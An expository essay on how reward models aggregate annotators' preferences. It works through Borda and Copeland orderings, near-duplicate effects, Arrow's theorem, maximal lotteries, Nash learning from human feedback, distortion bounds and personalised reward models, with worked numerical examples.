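A fitted reward model ranks responses by Borda count if developers have unlimited data about one prompt, they draw both responses in each comparison at random from the same fixed source, and the model can give each response any score. A response's Borda score here is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

Write *P*(*y*, *z*) for the share of annotators who prefer *y* to *z*, and count a response drawn against itself as a tie, so that *P*(*y*, *y*) is a half. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give then goes like this:

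1. Raise *y*'s score slightly. In comparisons with *z* that *y* wins, the loss falls at the rate 1 − σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)). In those that *y* loses, it rises at the rate σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)). Since *y* wins a share *P*(*y*, *z*) of them, the overall rate of change is σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y*, *z*).
2. When the total loss is as low as possible, no small change to *y*'s score can reduce it, so these rates must average zero over all the rivals. The average of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) therefore equals the average of *P*(*y*, *z*), which is *y*'s Borda score.
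3. Let *f*(*t*) be the average of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all the rivals. This is the same function for every response, and it always rises as *t* rises.
4. By step 2, *f*(*r*(*y*)) is *y*'s Borda score. So one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted score.

In 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a paper on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated the result about the Borda order in terms of training on human feedback.

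### Fitting the 55-to-45 profile

In the earlier example where the Borda count and majority voting gave different results, 55 people rank the options A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. If annotators with these rankings compare all three pairs equally often and we set A's score at 0, the reward model gives B a score of about 0.53 and C about −0.99.

| | Share of people | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
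| Prefer A to B | 55% | 37% |
| Prefer A to C | 55% | 73% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 82% |

The model gives B a 63% chance of being preferred to A, although 55% of people prefer A. All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel out for each option. A's predicted percentages against its two rivals, 37 and 73, add up to 110. Its true percentages, 55 and 55, have the same sum, which is A's Borda total.

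B wins because nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, and report the classic criticism that it gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones. Whether that is a fault depends on the prompt. A joke that half the readers love may be better than one that everyone finds acceptable. But a system that gives millions of people the same advice about a divisive subject has good reason to avoid a response that nearly half of them like least.

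The order also depends on which responses the annotators compare. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no scores fit the data exactly, training finds the closest fit, weighting each pair by how often it appears. In the 55-to-45 profile, A comes first if annotators compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare either of them with C. This could easily happen if the language model rarely writes C.

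Pukdee and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data exactly if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources. Developers can arrange this by having one generator write good responses and another write bad ones. But the data then reflect the developers' view of what is good, so this method doesn't help combine the views of annotators who disagree.

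### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's answer, treating the size of the majority as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to these labels ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Social choice theorists call this the Copeland rule.

In the 55-to-45 profile, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A now comes first. A never loses under these labels, so its score would grow without limit unless the developers also penalised large scores, which would leave the order as A, B, C. The annotators and their opinions are the same as before, but the winner has changed because of what may look like routine data cleaning.

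If each pair is labelled with the majority's choice, a Condorcet winner ranks first because it beats every rival and so has the most wins. But B's unanimous victory over C then counts the same as A's narrow victory over B, so the scores can't reflect the difference.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in several ways, with a different opening or a reordered list. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that these near-duplicates can change the scores of other responses.

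Condorcet's three rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) show how this happens. With one version of each response, all three get the same score. Suppose the language model writes C in two versions that annotators can hardly tell apart. Two thirds of annotators prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so the extra version gives B a second response that it usually beats and A a second that it usually loses to.

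| | A | B | Each version of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version of C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two versions of C | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Ten versions of C | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

B has moved ahead of A because of how often the language model repeated itself, which has nothing to do with what anyone prefers.

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. Each response is a point in a space where similar responses lie close together, and its weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response. Two versions of C split roughly the weight that one version would have had. If A, B and C started with equal weights, this restores the tie. The proof also requires that large scores are penalised and that a slight change to a response changes people's preferences only slightly.

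Weighting responses by similarity works only as well as the measure of similarity. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a curt refusal and a kind one are the same answer or different ones. If they count as one, they share a weight. If they count as two, refusals have more influence over all the other scores. Developers no longer have to find and delete duplicates, but they do have to justify which differences between responses matter.

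### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count never ranks Y above X if everyone prefers X to Y. A reward model can, because it calculates scores from features of the responses instead of setting each score independently. It must do this to score responses that no annotator has seen. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. They proved that training these models with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with a wide family of similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

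Their proof uses six responses with two features. To make it concrete, let the features be detail and caution, measured relative to response 5. Suppose 60% of people like detail and care three times as much about caution, while 40% dislike detail and don't care about caution:

| Response | Detail | Caution | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
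| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers response 6 to response 5, the 60% because it is more cautious and the 40% because it is less detailed. But if annotators compare all the pairs equally often, the fitted weights are about 0.22 for detail and 0.09 for caution, so response 6 scores below response 5.

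There are 15 pairs, and people split 60 to 40 on all of them except 5 against 6. Most of the pairs contain two very different responses, and the model can predict those choices quite well from detail alone, because the responses form three evenly spaced groups at about 2, 1 and 0. The model therefore needs little weight on caution. Getting 5 and 6 the wrong way round adds very little to the loss, because the two are so alike that their scores are nearly equal anyway. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the original proof contains an incorrect weight, which can be corrected. The weights in this example avoid the error.)

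Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the reversal to the limit that disagreement places on the size of the model's weights. When people disagree about a pair of responses, a large gap between the two scores adds a lot to the loss for everyone who prefers the lower-scored one, whichever it is. Pairs that are common, or whose responses are far apart, have the most influence on how the model sets its weights within this limit.

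The problem can still occur with more flexible formulas. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and for scores from a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its weights. Their example needs eight responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough formula could fit any particular list of responses, but for each degree there is a longer list on which the problem occurs.

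They also treat the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that annotators or AI systems apply when they compare responses. A response could then score higher than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. This reading makes the result more relevant to ranking values and makes unanimity more likely, since a few principles will agree far more often than thousands of people.

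These theorems show that reversals are possible, but not that they are common or large. In the table, the two scores differ by only 0.02, which would hardly affect what a language model writes. Ge and colleagues also hold the features fixed, whereas many developers train them along with the weights. Still, developers who rely on the Borda result for reassurance can't assume that their reward model has even this basic property.

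### Attempts to restore unanimity

Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that chooses a reward model's linear weights using only the majority winner of each comparison will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Such a rule treats a 100 to 0 vote the same as a 51 to 49 vote, so when no available weights satisfy every majority, it may violate the unanimous preference.

Their own rule therefore uses both kinds of information. It ranks first the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could rank first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on, without ever placing a response above one that everyone prefers to it. It also follows the majority on every pair whenever some set of weights can. But it requires the majority's preference on every pair, which developers would have to estimate from far fewer comparisons. It also assumes that some weights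 reproduce each person's ranking. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, linear weights can rank them only from lowest to highest or from highest to lowest, so no weights reproduce the ranking of someone who likes the middle one best.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They let the model add a separate correction to each response's score, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. In the six-response example, adding 0.02 to response 6 would put it above response 5. But this correction applies only to response 6. If the system later writes a new response that is slightly less detailed and slightly more cautious than response 5, the model has no correction for it and makes the same mistake.

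For this reason they propose a second method, which penalises the weights directly for each preference they get wrong. On human judgements from the Machine Deliberation project, its weights violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than ordinary Bradley–Terry weights, a useful improvement that still left most of the violations.

Hollender and Kraiczy change the comparisons instead of the loss. They prove that, under some further assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the model may go against a consistent set of majority preferences. The condition is also hard to meet because a language model's responses vary much more in some features than in others. Developers could come closer to meeting it by choosing which pairs to show annotators.

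Another possibility is to give the reward model more features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and more features reduce it. The second comes from patterns of disagreement that no single score can fit, such as majority cycles. More features can increase this second part by separating responses that the model used to group together. In experiments on data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

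With unlimited data and a free choice of formula, a model given extra features would fit at least as well as before, because it can always give a new feature no weight. The rise in total error that Dong and colleagues measured therefore probably reflects limited data or imperfect training. Their division of the error is more useful as a warning that a better description of the responses can't remove disagreement between annotators.

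### The same labels from different people

A label records which response an annotator chose, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Utilitarians want to know the strength of each preference. Halpern and colleagues explain why pooled labels don't reveal it, even if every annotator chooses randomly with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula.

Take two populations comparing A with B. In each, one third of the people have a clear preference and the others lean mildly the opposite way:

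| | One third choose A | Two thirds choose A | All choices for A | Average score of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 90% of the time | 30% of the time | 50% | 0.17 |
| Second population | 10% of the time | 70% of the time | 50% | −0.17 |

By the formula, someone who chooses A 90% of the time has a difference of 2.20 between her scores for A and B, and someone who chooses A 30% of the time has a difference of −0.85. The average difference in the first population is (2.20 − 0.85 − 0.85)/3, or 0.17. So A has the higher total score in the first population and B has the higher total in the second, but each population chooses A and B equally often. A reward model would therefore give A and B equal scores in both cases, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't change that.

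Even these averages treat a point on one person's scale as equal to a point on another's. A person who chooses A 90% of the time may care deeply about A, or may just read carefully. Robbins would have said that we can't tell which from the labels.

Researchers have proposed collecting more than one choice from each annotator. If everyone is indifferent between two responses, or if half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, a single choice from each person gives a 50–50 split. Two choices from each person can distinguish these cases, because indifferent people will often contradict themselves and people with strong preferences won't. Halpern and colleagues report proving that, if preferences depend on features in a simple way, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed.

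Without such an assumption, two answers per person may be too few to reveal the distribution. If we asked everyone in the table the same question twice, 33% would choose A both times in each population. Even if two answers are enough, developers still need a common scale before they can add up people's preferences.

Response times might also help, since people tend to hesitate when two options are close in value. But they may hesitate when the difference is large but hard to see. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that labels don't distinguish these two cases. He models each choice as the true difference in value multiplied by the annotator's attention to it, plus any habit or bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Labels alone aren't enough to separate the effects of value, attention and bias.

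The 55-to-45 figures can illustrate this too. Suppose that every annotator would, after careful thought, rank the responses A, B, C. B and C have the same layout, so a mistake in C is easy to spot when they are compared, and almost everyone chooses B. A is better than both, but its layout is different and its advantage is hard to notice, so only 55% choose it over B and only 55% choose it over C. These are the same labels as before, so the model again puts B first, although this time everyone would prefer A on reflection. Xing gives a similar example in which every majority is right and the fitted order is wrong.

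More labels of the same kind can't correct an order that attention has distorted, because the fitted scores are already what unlimited data would produce. Xing shows that even where attention doesn't distort the order, halving annotators' attention means they need to provide about four times as many labels to show which response is better. In an experiment on visual judgements, he finds evidence that response times carry information about the size of a difference that single labels lack. For long answers to hard questions, giving annotators extra time or help with checking facts may be more useful. That would reduce errors, and the remaining disagreement would be better evidence of a difference in values.

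### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that Arrow's theorem applies to rules for combining annotators' preferences. If such a rule respects unanimity, gives a transitive result and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, one annotator must be a dictator. Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems democratically.

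Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are more cautious, because training a reward model differs from holding an election. In the standard theory of elections, every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. A reward model has to score an unlimited range of responses, each annotator sees only a few of them, and the annotators may not be typical of the system's eventual users. Dai and Fleisig therefore reformulate some of the usual conditions, including unanimity, to cover responses and people outside the training data. They think other conditions, such as the requirement that an option most people rank first must win, have no clear equivalent when the aim is to score every response rather than pick one winner.

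These differences matter for deciding which conditions to want, but the theorem still applies. For any three responses and a fixed plan for who compares what, the training procedure turns the annotators' rankings into an ordering, so it is an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense. The procedure uses only part of each person's ranking, and since no rule can meet Arrow's conditions even with the full rankings, this one can't either.

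If the scores are free and all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted rule handles every profile, produces an ordering, respects unanimity and has no dictator. By Arrow's theorem it must therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it does so in the same way as the Borda count. If the 45 people in the 55-to-45 profile move C to the bottom of their ranking, A ends up 0.20 ahead of B instead of 0.53 behind. Taking majority votes first doesn't restore independence, because the number of rivals a response beats also depends on responses other than the two being compared.

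So Mishra is right that the theorem applies, but it supports less than he claims, because developers can still have good reason to prefer one rule to another. Someone who accepts the conditions from which Maskin derived the Borda count has an argument for the ordinary way of fitting a reward model. But as the near-duplicates show, that argument doesn't consider whether the other responses tell us how much people care. Violating independence does little harm when they do, and much more when they only reflect what the language model happened to write.

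Mishra also applies Sen's liberal paradox, and concludes that training can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. His example has two annotators and three possible outputs, which say that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them complicated, fascist, not fascist. The other ranks them not fascist, complicated, fascist. Mishra gives the second annotator the final say on two of the pairs, but this produces no contradiction, because the second annotator's ranking satisfies both rights and unanimity. Sen's cycle requires the first annotator to have the final say between "fascist" and "not fascist". It is hard to see why either annotator should have such a right, since it would govern what a system tells everyone else, not just what the annotator reads at home.

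His practical advice is better than his use of the theorems. He recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use, for example in the document that describes each model. The 55-to-45 profile supports this advice, because fitting the labels directly ranks B first, while taking majority votes beforehand ranks A first. Anyone checking the system would also need to know how the developers chose which pairs to compare, because comparing A with B more often is enough to change the winner.

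## Whether an AI system needs a single ordering

A reward model ranks every response it scores, but a system that answers questions only has to choose one response at a time. If it can choose well without a complete ranking, cycles and gaps in people's preferences may matter less than the impossibility theorems suggest.

### When scores can match every majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, asked when a reward model's scores can agree with the majority on every pair of responses. They proved that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. To match a cycle, a response would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, each response's score can be the number of other responses it beats.

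Suitable scores may exist even if training doesn't produce them. The majority preferences in the 55-to-45 profile contain no cycle, but ordinary training still scores B above A.

Liu and colleagues also proved that, with at least three annotators, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that annotators' rankings follow the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight, and that these weights stay within fixed limits. Each annotator draws a top response with a probability proportional to its weight, then draws the next in the same way from those that remain, until all are ranked.

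The reason is easiest to see when all the weights are equal. Three annotators then have a 12 in 216 chance, or 5.6%, of forming a cycle over any particular three responses. We can divide 300 responses into 100 separate sets of three, each independent of the others. The chance that none contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

But these cycles can come from asking too few people. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the whole population, 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model fits these figures perfectly, and there is no cycle. A sample of three annotators still has a 2.5% chance of producing a cycle, but that chance falls towards zero as the sample grows. Liu and colleagues instead fix the number of annotators and keep adding responses. Since the weights stay within fixed limits, many responses will have almost the same weight,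 and a small sample can easily put those in the wrong order. Such mistakes do little harm, because people hardly prefer one of these responses to another.

The Luce model also leaves out groups with lasting differences, such as people who put liberty first and people who put equality first. Such differences could produce cycles that adding annotators wouldn't remove, as in Condorcet's example. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect people's values to form cycles.

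### Looking for cycles among annotators

Liu and colleagues calculate that about 6% of the ways to divide annotators among the six rankings of three responses give a cycle. Their simulation treats every division as equally likely, the same assumption that gave 6.25% for elections, so the figure isn't a measurement of real annotators. As evidence that human preferences are cyclic, they cite research on voters choosing between parties. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work that includes Tversky's experiments on students choosing between gambles. Neither the voting research nor Tversky's experiments measured how often annotators' majorities form cycles over AI responses.

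Counting cycles in ordinary training data would not be enough to measure this, because only one person may have labelled each pair. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 84% prefer A to C. If a different annotator compares each pair, the three labels will form a cycle about 15% of the time, even though the population has a clear ordering. Researchers would need many people to compare all three pairs.

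Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their reward model gives each response a score, as usual, but also adds a term for each pair of responses, so it can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. With one small language model, this raised accuracy by 1.23% on a test of identifying better responses. The gain may come partly from the reward model's greater flexibility, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are.

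*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) describes earlier work by Xu and colleagues, who found that language models make intransitive choices when comparing responses. Language models are also sensitive to the order and wording of the options, so the rate of cycles in their choices can't be used as an estimate of the human rate.

### Choosing by lottery

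A system that faces a cycle could choose at random. A maximal lottery does this with probabilities set so that, on average, no other option or lottery beats it by majority. In the three-person cycle, it gives A, B and C a one-third chance each.

The lottery ties on average with always choosing A. One third of the time it also picks A, which is a tie. One third of the time it picks B, which loses to A by two votes to one, and one third of the time it picks C, which beats A by two to one. The same is true against always choosing B or always choosing C. Other lotteries do worse. For example, tossing a coin between A and B loses on average to always choosing A.

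If the majorities in a cycle of three differ in size, the chances do too. Each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two:

| A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 70–30 | 55–45 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 70–30 | 70–30 | 55–45 | 44% | 11% | 44% |

A has the highest chance in the first row because only C beats it, and C loses heavily to B. If a tenth of the people move A from just below B to just above it, A's chance falls, as the second row shows, even though nobody has ranked it lower. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts this failure against maximal lotteries, since gaining support should never hurt an option. The Borda count doesn't have this problem.

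If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the lottery always picks the fourth. The system can therefore choose without ranking the other three.

Liu and colleagues also prove that under the Luce model, the chance of having a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses grows, even if one response starts with a large advantage. Again, the number of annotators matters. If one response has a weight of 4 and every rival has a weight of 1, 80% of people prefer that response to any given rival. With three annotators, each rival has about a 10% chance of beating it, and a hundred rivals will almost certainly include one that does. With 101 annotators, each rival's chance is less than one in ten billion.

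### Nash learning from human feedback

Nobody can write out a lottery over every possible answer to a question, so developers need a way to train a language model towards one. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

1. Developers train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first.
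2. The language model plays a game against another version of itself. Each version writes a response, and each wins the share of people predicted to prefer its response.
3. Training continues towards a Nash equilibrium, where neither version could gain by changing how often it writes each response.

In the three-person cycle, one version could beat another that always wrote the same response, so the only equilibrium is for both versions to write each response a third of the time. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equilibrium for a single prompt is exactly the maximal lottery if there are finitely many possible responses and the developers add no penalty for drifting from the language model's earlier behaviour. In practice developers do add this penalty, so the system ends up somewhere between the maximal lottery and its earlier behaviour.

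### How much welfare each method can lose

Both standard reward learning and Nash learning rely on the share of people who prefer one response to another, so both can miss how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare this can cost. They assume that each response gives each person a utility between 0 and 1. A person prefers *y* to *z* with probability

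σ(β(*u*(*y*) − *u*(*z*))),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If β is 5, a person chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of cases, and a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in 62%.

A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of what was possible. For large β, and with unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues found these bounds:

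| | No limit on drifting from earlier behaviour | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| Standard reward learning | At least β, and at most proportional to β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

If developers limit drift and don't draw the two responses in each pair independently, standard reward learning can have arbitrarily high distortion even when β is fixed. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee distortion below β/2, so no method can give a better guarantee than Nash learning.

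An example shows where the β/2 comes from. Suppose β is 5 and there are 100 responses. About 20% of people value response A at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value A at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When people compare A with any other response, they split almost exactly evenly, because the strong preferences of the 20% offset the mild preferences of the 80%. They also split evenly on every other pair, since nobody prefers either response. The labels don't distinguish A from the rest, so a method that treats the responses alike will choose A one time in a hundred. But A has an average utility of 0.2 and each of the others has 0.08, so the method gets about 40% of the average utility it would get by always choosing A.

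The bound gets worse as people choose more reliably, because mild preferences then look almost as strong as intense ones. If β were 50, for example, someone would choose a response worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

The bounds are a good reason to prefer Nash learning if developers care about total utility and are worried about the worst case, but they don't show that it does better in a typical case. In the 55-to-45 profile, the maximal lottery always picks A, the Condorcet winner. If the 45 people who rank A last care much more than the other 55, B has the higher total utility, and ordinary reward learning finds B. Gölz and colleagues also assume that everyone's utilities run between the same limits and that everyone has the same β, but Robbins argued that such comparisons between people can't be verified.

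### What a random answer leaves open

A maximal lottery allows a system to choose, but it doesn't show which answer is better. Suppose people's preferences over three medical treatments form a cycle. If a patient asks which to have, the system will recommend one of the three at random, and it may recommend a different one if she asks again. Randomising treats the supporters of each treatment fairly, but it gives the patient no reason to follow the recommendation.

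She might be better off with a fourth response, which explains what people disagree about and leaves the choice to her. If a majority prefers it to each of the others, it is the Condorcet winner, and the lottery will always pick it. So developers should check that the candidates include such a response before they let the language model choose at random.

Random choice is more dangerous for a system that acts in several steps. If the system chooses at random again at every step, it may start one plan and then undo it to start another. It should choose once and keep to the result unless it learns something new.

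Liu and colleagues credit Nash learning with being able to preserve minority preferences, because it may spread its answers over several responses. It does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues point out that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, both Nash learning and standard reward learning will always choose it, at least without a penalty for drift. If a few people change their minds, the system will switch entirely to the other response.

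An alternative is to follow a randomly chosen person's first choice, so that a response that 30% of people rank first appears 30% of the time. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. But developers can't always work out people's first choices from pairwise comparisons:

| | Half the people | The other half | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | A, B, C | C, B, A | A and C |
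| Second population | B, A, C | C, A, B | B and C |

In both populations, people split evenly on every pair, so the comparisons are identical.

Kim and colleagues therefore find all the sets of first-choice shares that are consistent with the comparisons, and use them to build a policy that gives each group's favourite a reasonable chance. Sometimes only one set is possible. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its smallest share against any rival. In the 55-to-45 profile, this means at most 55% for A, 45% for B and nothing for C. The shares must add up to 100%, so A gets exactly 55% and B gets 45%.

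Proportional answers suit questions of taste, such as which film to watch. They are a bad idea when some people prefer dangerous advice, because a system would give that advice 5% of the time if 5% of people ranked it first. Developers can adjust Kim and colleagues' method to choose the Condorcet winner more often. The right setting depends on the subject of the question, and developers can't determine it from annotators' comparisons alone.

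### Several reward models at once

Developers can also keep people's rankings separate. In the three-person cycle, no single set of scores matches all the majorities, but three reward models, one for each person, match everyone's rankings. Many methods group annotators by demographics or by how they choose, then train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues instead look for a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators', without grouping the annotators first.

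Again, the comparisons may not determine a unique set of reward models. A pair of models that rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A fits both populations in the table above, and so does a pair that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. To tell the two pairs apart, developers need to know which labels came from the same person.

Developers with several reward models have to decide how to use them. A system can show the user an answer from each, combine the answers into a consensus statement, let the user pick one, choose one at random, or hold a vote. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), each person's reward model is a weighted mix of a few shared scoring functions, so developers can add someone new without retraining the whole system. A "jury" of these personal models ranks several responses, and a voting rule picks the winner.

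Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices. Adding a near-copy of an existing response doesn't change the result, so this rule is less vulnerable to a language model that repeats itself. But when she tried other rules and other juries, the results sometimes changed substantially. Her jurors were simulated people with sixteenth-, twentieth- and twenty-first-century moral outlooks, and each period got a third of the seats. Whether sixteenth-century opinions deserve that many is a value judgment that the vote can't settle, because its result depends on who is on the jury.

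A jury is easier to scrutinize than a single reward model because anyone can see who voted for what and which rule combined the votes, and can object to either. A jury also doesn't need one permanent ordering of all responses, because it only has to choose from the few it is given.

### Personalised models and shared decisions

People who want different answers could each have a system that follows their own preferences. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. A single system trained on their combined judgements will favour directness, but personal systems could satisfy everyone. She reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a set of personalised language tasks.

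Tailoring answers to each person works well for style and detail. One person can get a short answer and another a long one, so people don't need to agree on an ordering.

Some decisions bind everyone. A post on a forum either stays up or comes down, and a donated kidney can go to only one patient. If an AI system helps make such decisions and each person has a personal model, the models' recommendations will differ and someone must still choose between them. An answer that only one person reads, such as instructions for making a weapon, may also affect other people.

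Gârbacea would limit personalisation with safety rules that apply to all users. People disagree about those rules too, so they have to settle them collectively. She also calls personalisation a "Pareto improvement", a change in which some people gain and nobody loses. This is true only if people don't care what other users' systems say. In Sen's example, personalised systems would recommend *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to Lewd and not to Prude. Prude would object, because he cares more about what Lewd reads than what he reads himself.

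### Does disagreement make alignment impossible?

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that no single system can be morally aligned with everyone. They assume that each group either accepts or rejects each possible action. A system is universally aligned if it only ever takes actions that every group accepts. Their argument has three assumptions:

1. Each group has a consistent moral view.
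2. In some situation, one group accepts an action that another rejects.
3. The system must take an action that at least one group accepts, so it can't just refuse to act.

Their conclusion that no system can be aligned with all groups doesn't follow. Suppose someone asks about assisted dying. One group accepts either an answer in favour of it or a balanced account of the debate, while another accepts only the balanced account. The groups disagree about an action, as the second assumption requires, but a system that always gives the balanced account satisfies both. The conclusion follows only if, in some situation, no action is acceptable to every group. Alignment in this sense is then impossible, but only because the definition gives every group a veto.

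Habib and colleagues next consider a case where each group accepts only its own action and rejects all the others. They claim that a system which maximises welfare will choose each action equally often, and so will be misaligned with every group. Three groups are enough to test this, if a group gets 1 when the system takes its action and 0 otherwise:

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Worst-off group |
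|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take group 1's action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose between the first two at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose among all three at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

All the policies have the same total welfare, so maximising it gives no reason to choose the last one. Always taking group 1's action is just as good by this standard, and it aligns the system completely with group 1. The worst-off-first rule would imply equal chances. Habib and colleagues cite the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, but it concerns voters' reasons to lie and doesn't imply equal chances either.

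Finally, they let groups approve of actions by degrees. Each group gives its favourite action a value of 1 and every other action a low value ε, and it is satisfied if the average value of the system's actions reaches a threshold τ. If the system is equally likely to take each group's favourite, each of *N* groups gets an average of (1 + (*N* − 1)ε)/*N*, which falls below τ once *N* exceeds (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If ε is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, three groups are enough to leave everyone dissatisfied. But this assumes there is no good compromise. If all three groups gave some other action 0.6, a system that always took it would satisfy them all.

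*Mission Impossible* shows that a system can't please every group when no single response meets all their demands. This is true, but showing it doesn't require a theory of aggregation. The paper's practical proposals are stronger. For example, Habib and colleagues want developers to ask people which responses they find acceptable, and not only which of two they prefer. The answers would show whether any response is acceptable to everyone. If one is, a system can use it without ranking the others.

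### The preferences of trained models

Researchers have begun to test whether the choices a trained AI system makes fit a single ordering. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between questions to answer or tasks to do, and then start on what they chose. In one experiment, each model compared every pair in 20 sets of ten questions. The researchers measured coherence by the chance that three randomly chosen options form a cycle, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. More capable models had fewer cycles.

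More capable models also had stronger preferences, which may largely explain why their preferences formed fewer cycles. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. As its preferences get stronger, chance affects fewer of its choices, so cycles become rarer even if its underlying preferences are no more coherent.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether seven models with public weights make inconsistent choices that chance can't explain. They repeatedly asked each model to compare 50 items on tasks such as choosing the funnier joke or the person a runaway car should hit. If a model's choices come from a single set of scores plus random noise, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, then it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. GPT-OSS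 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many orderings each model effectively used:

| Model | Whom the car should hit | Which US city has more people |
|---|---|---|
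| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
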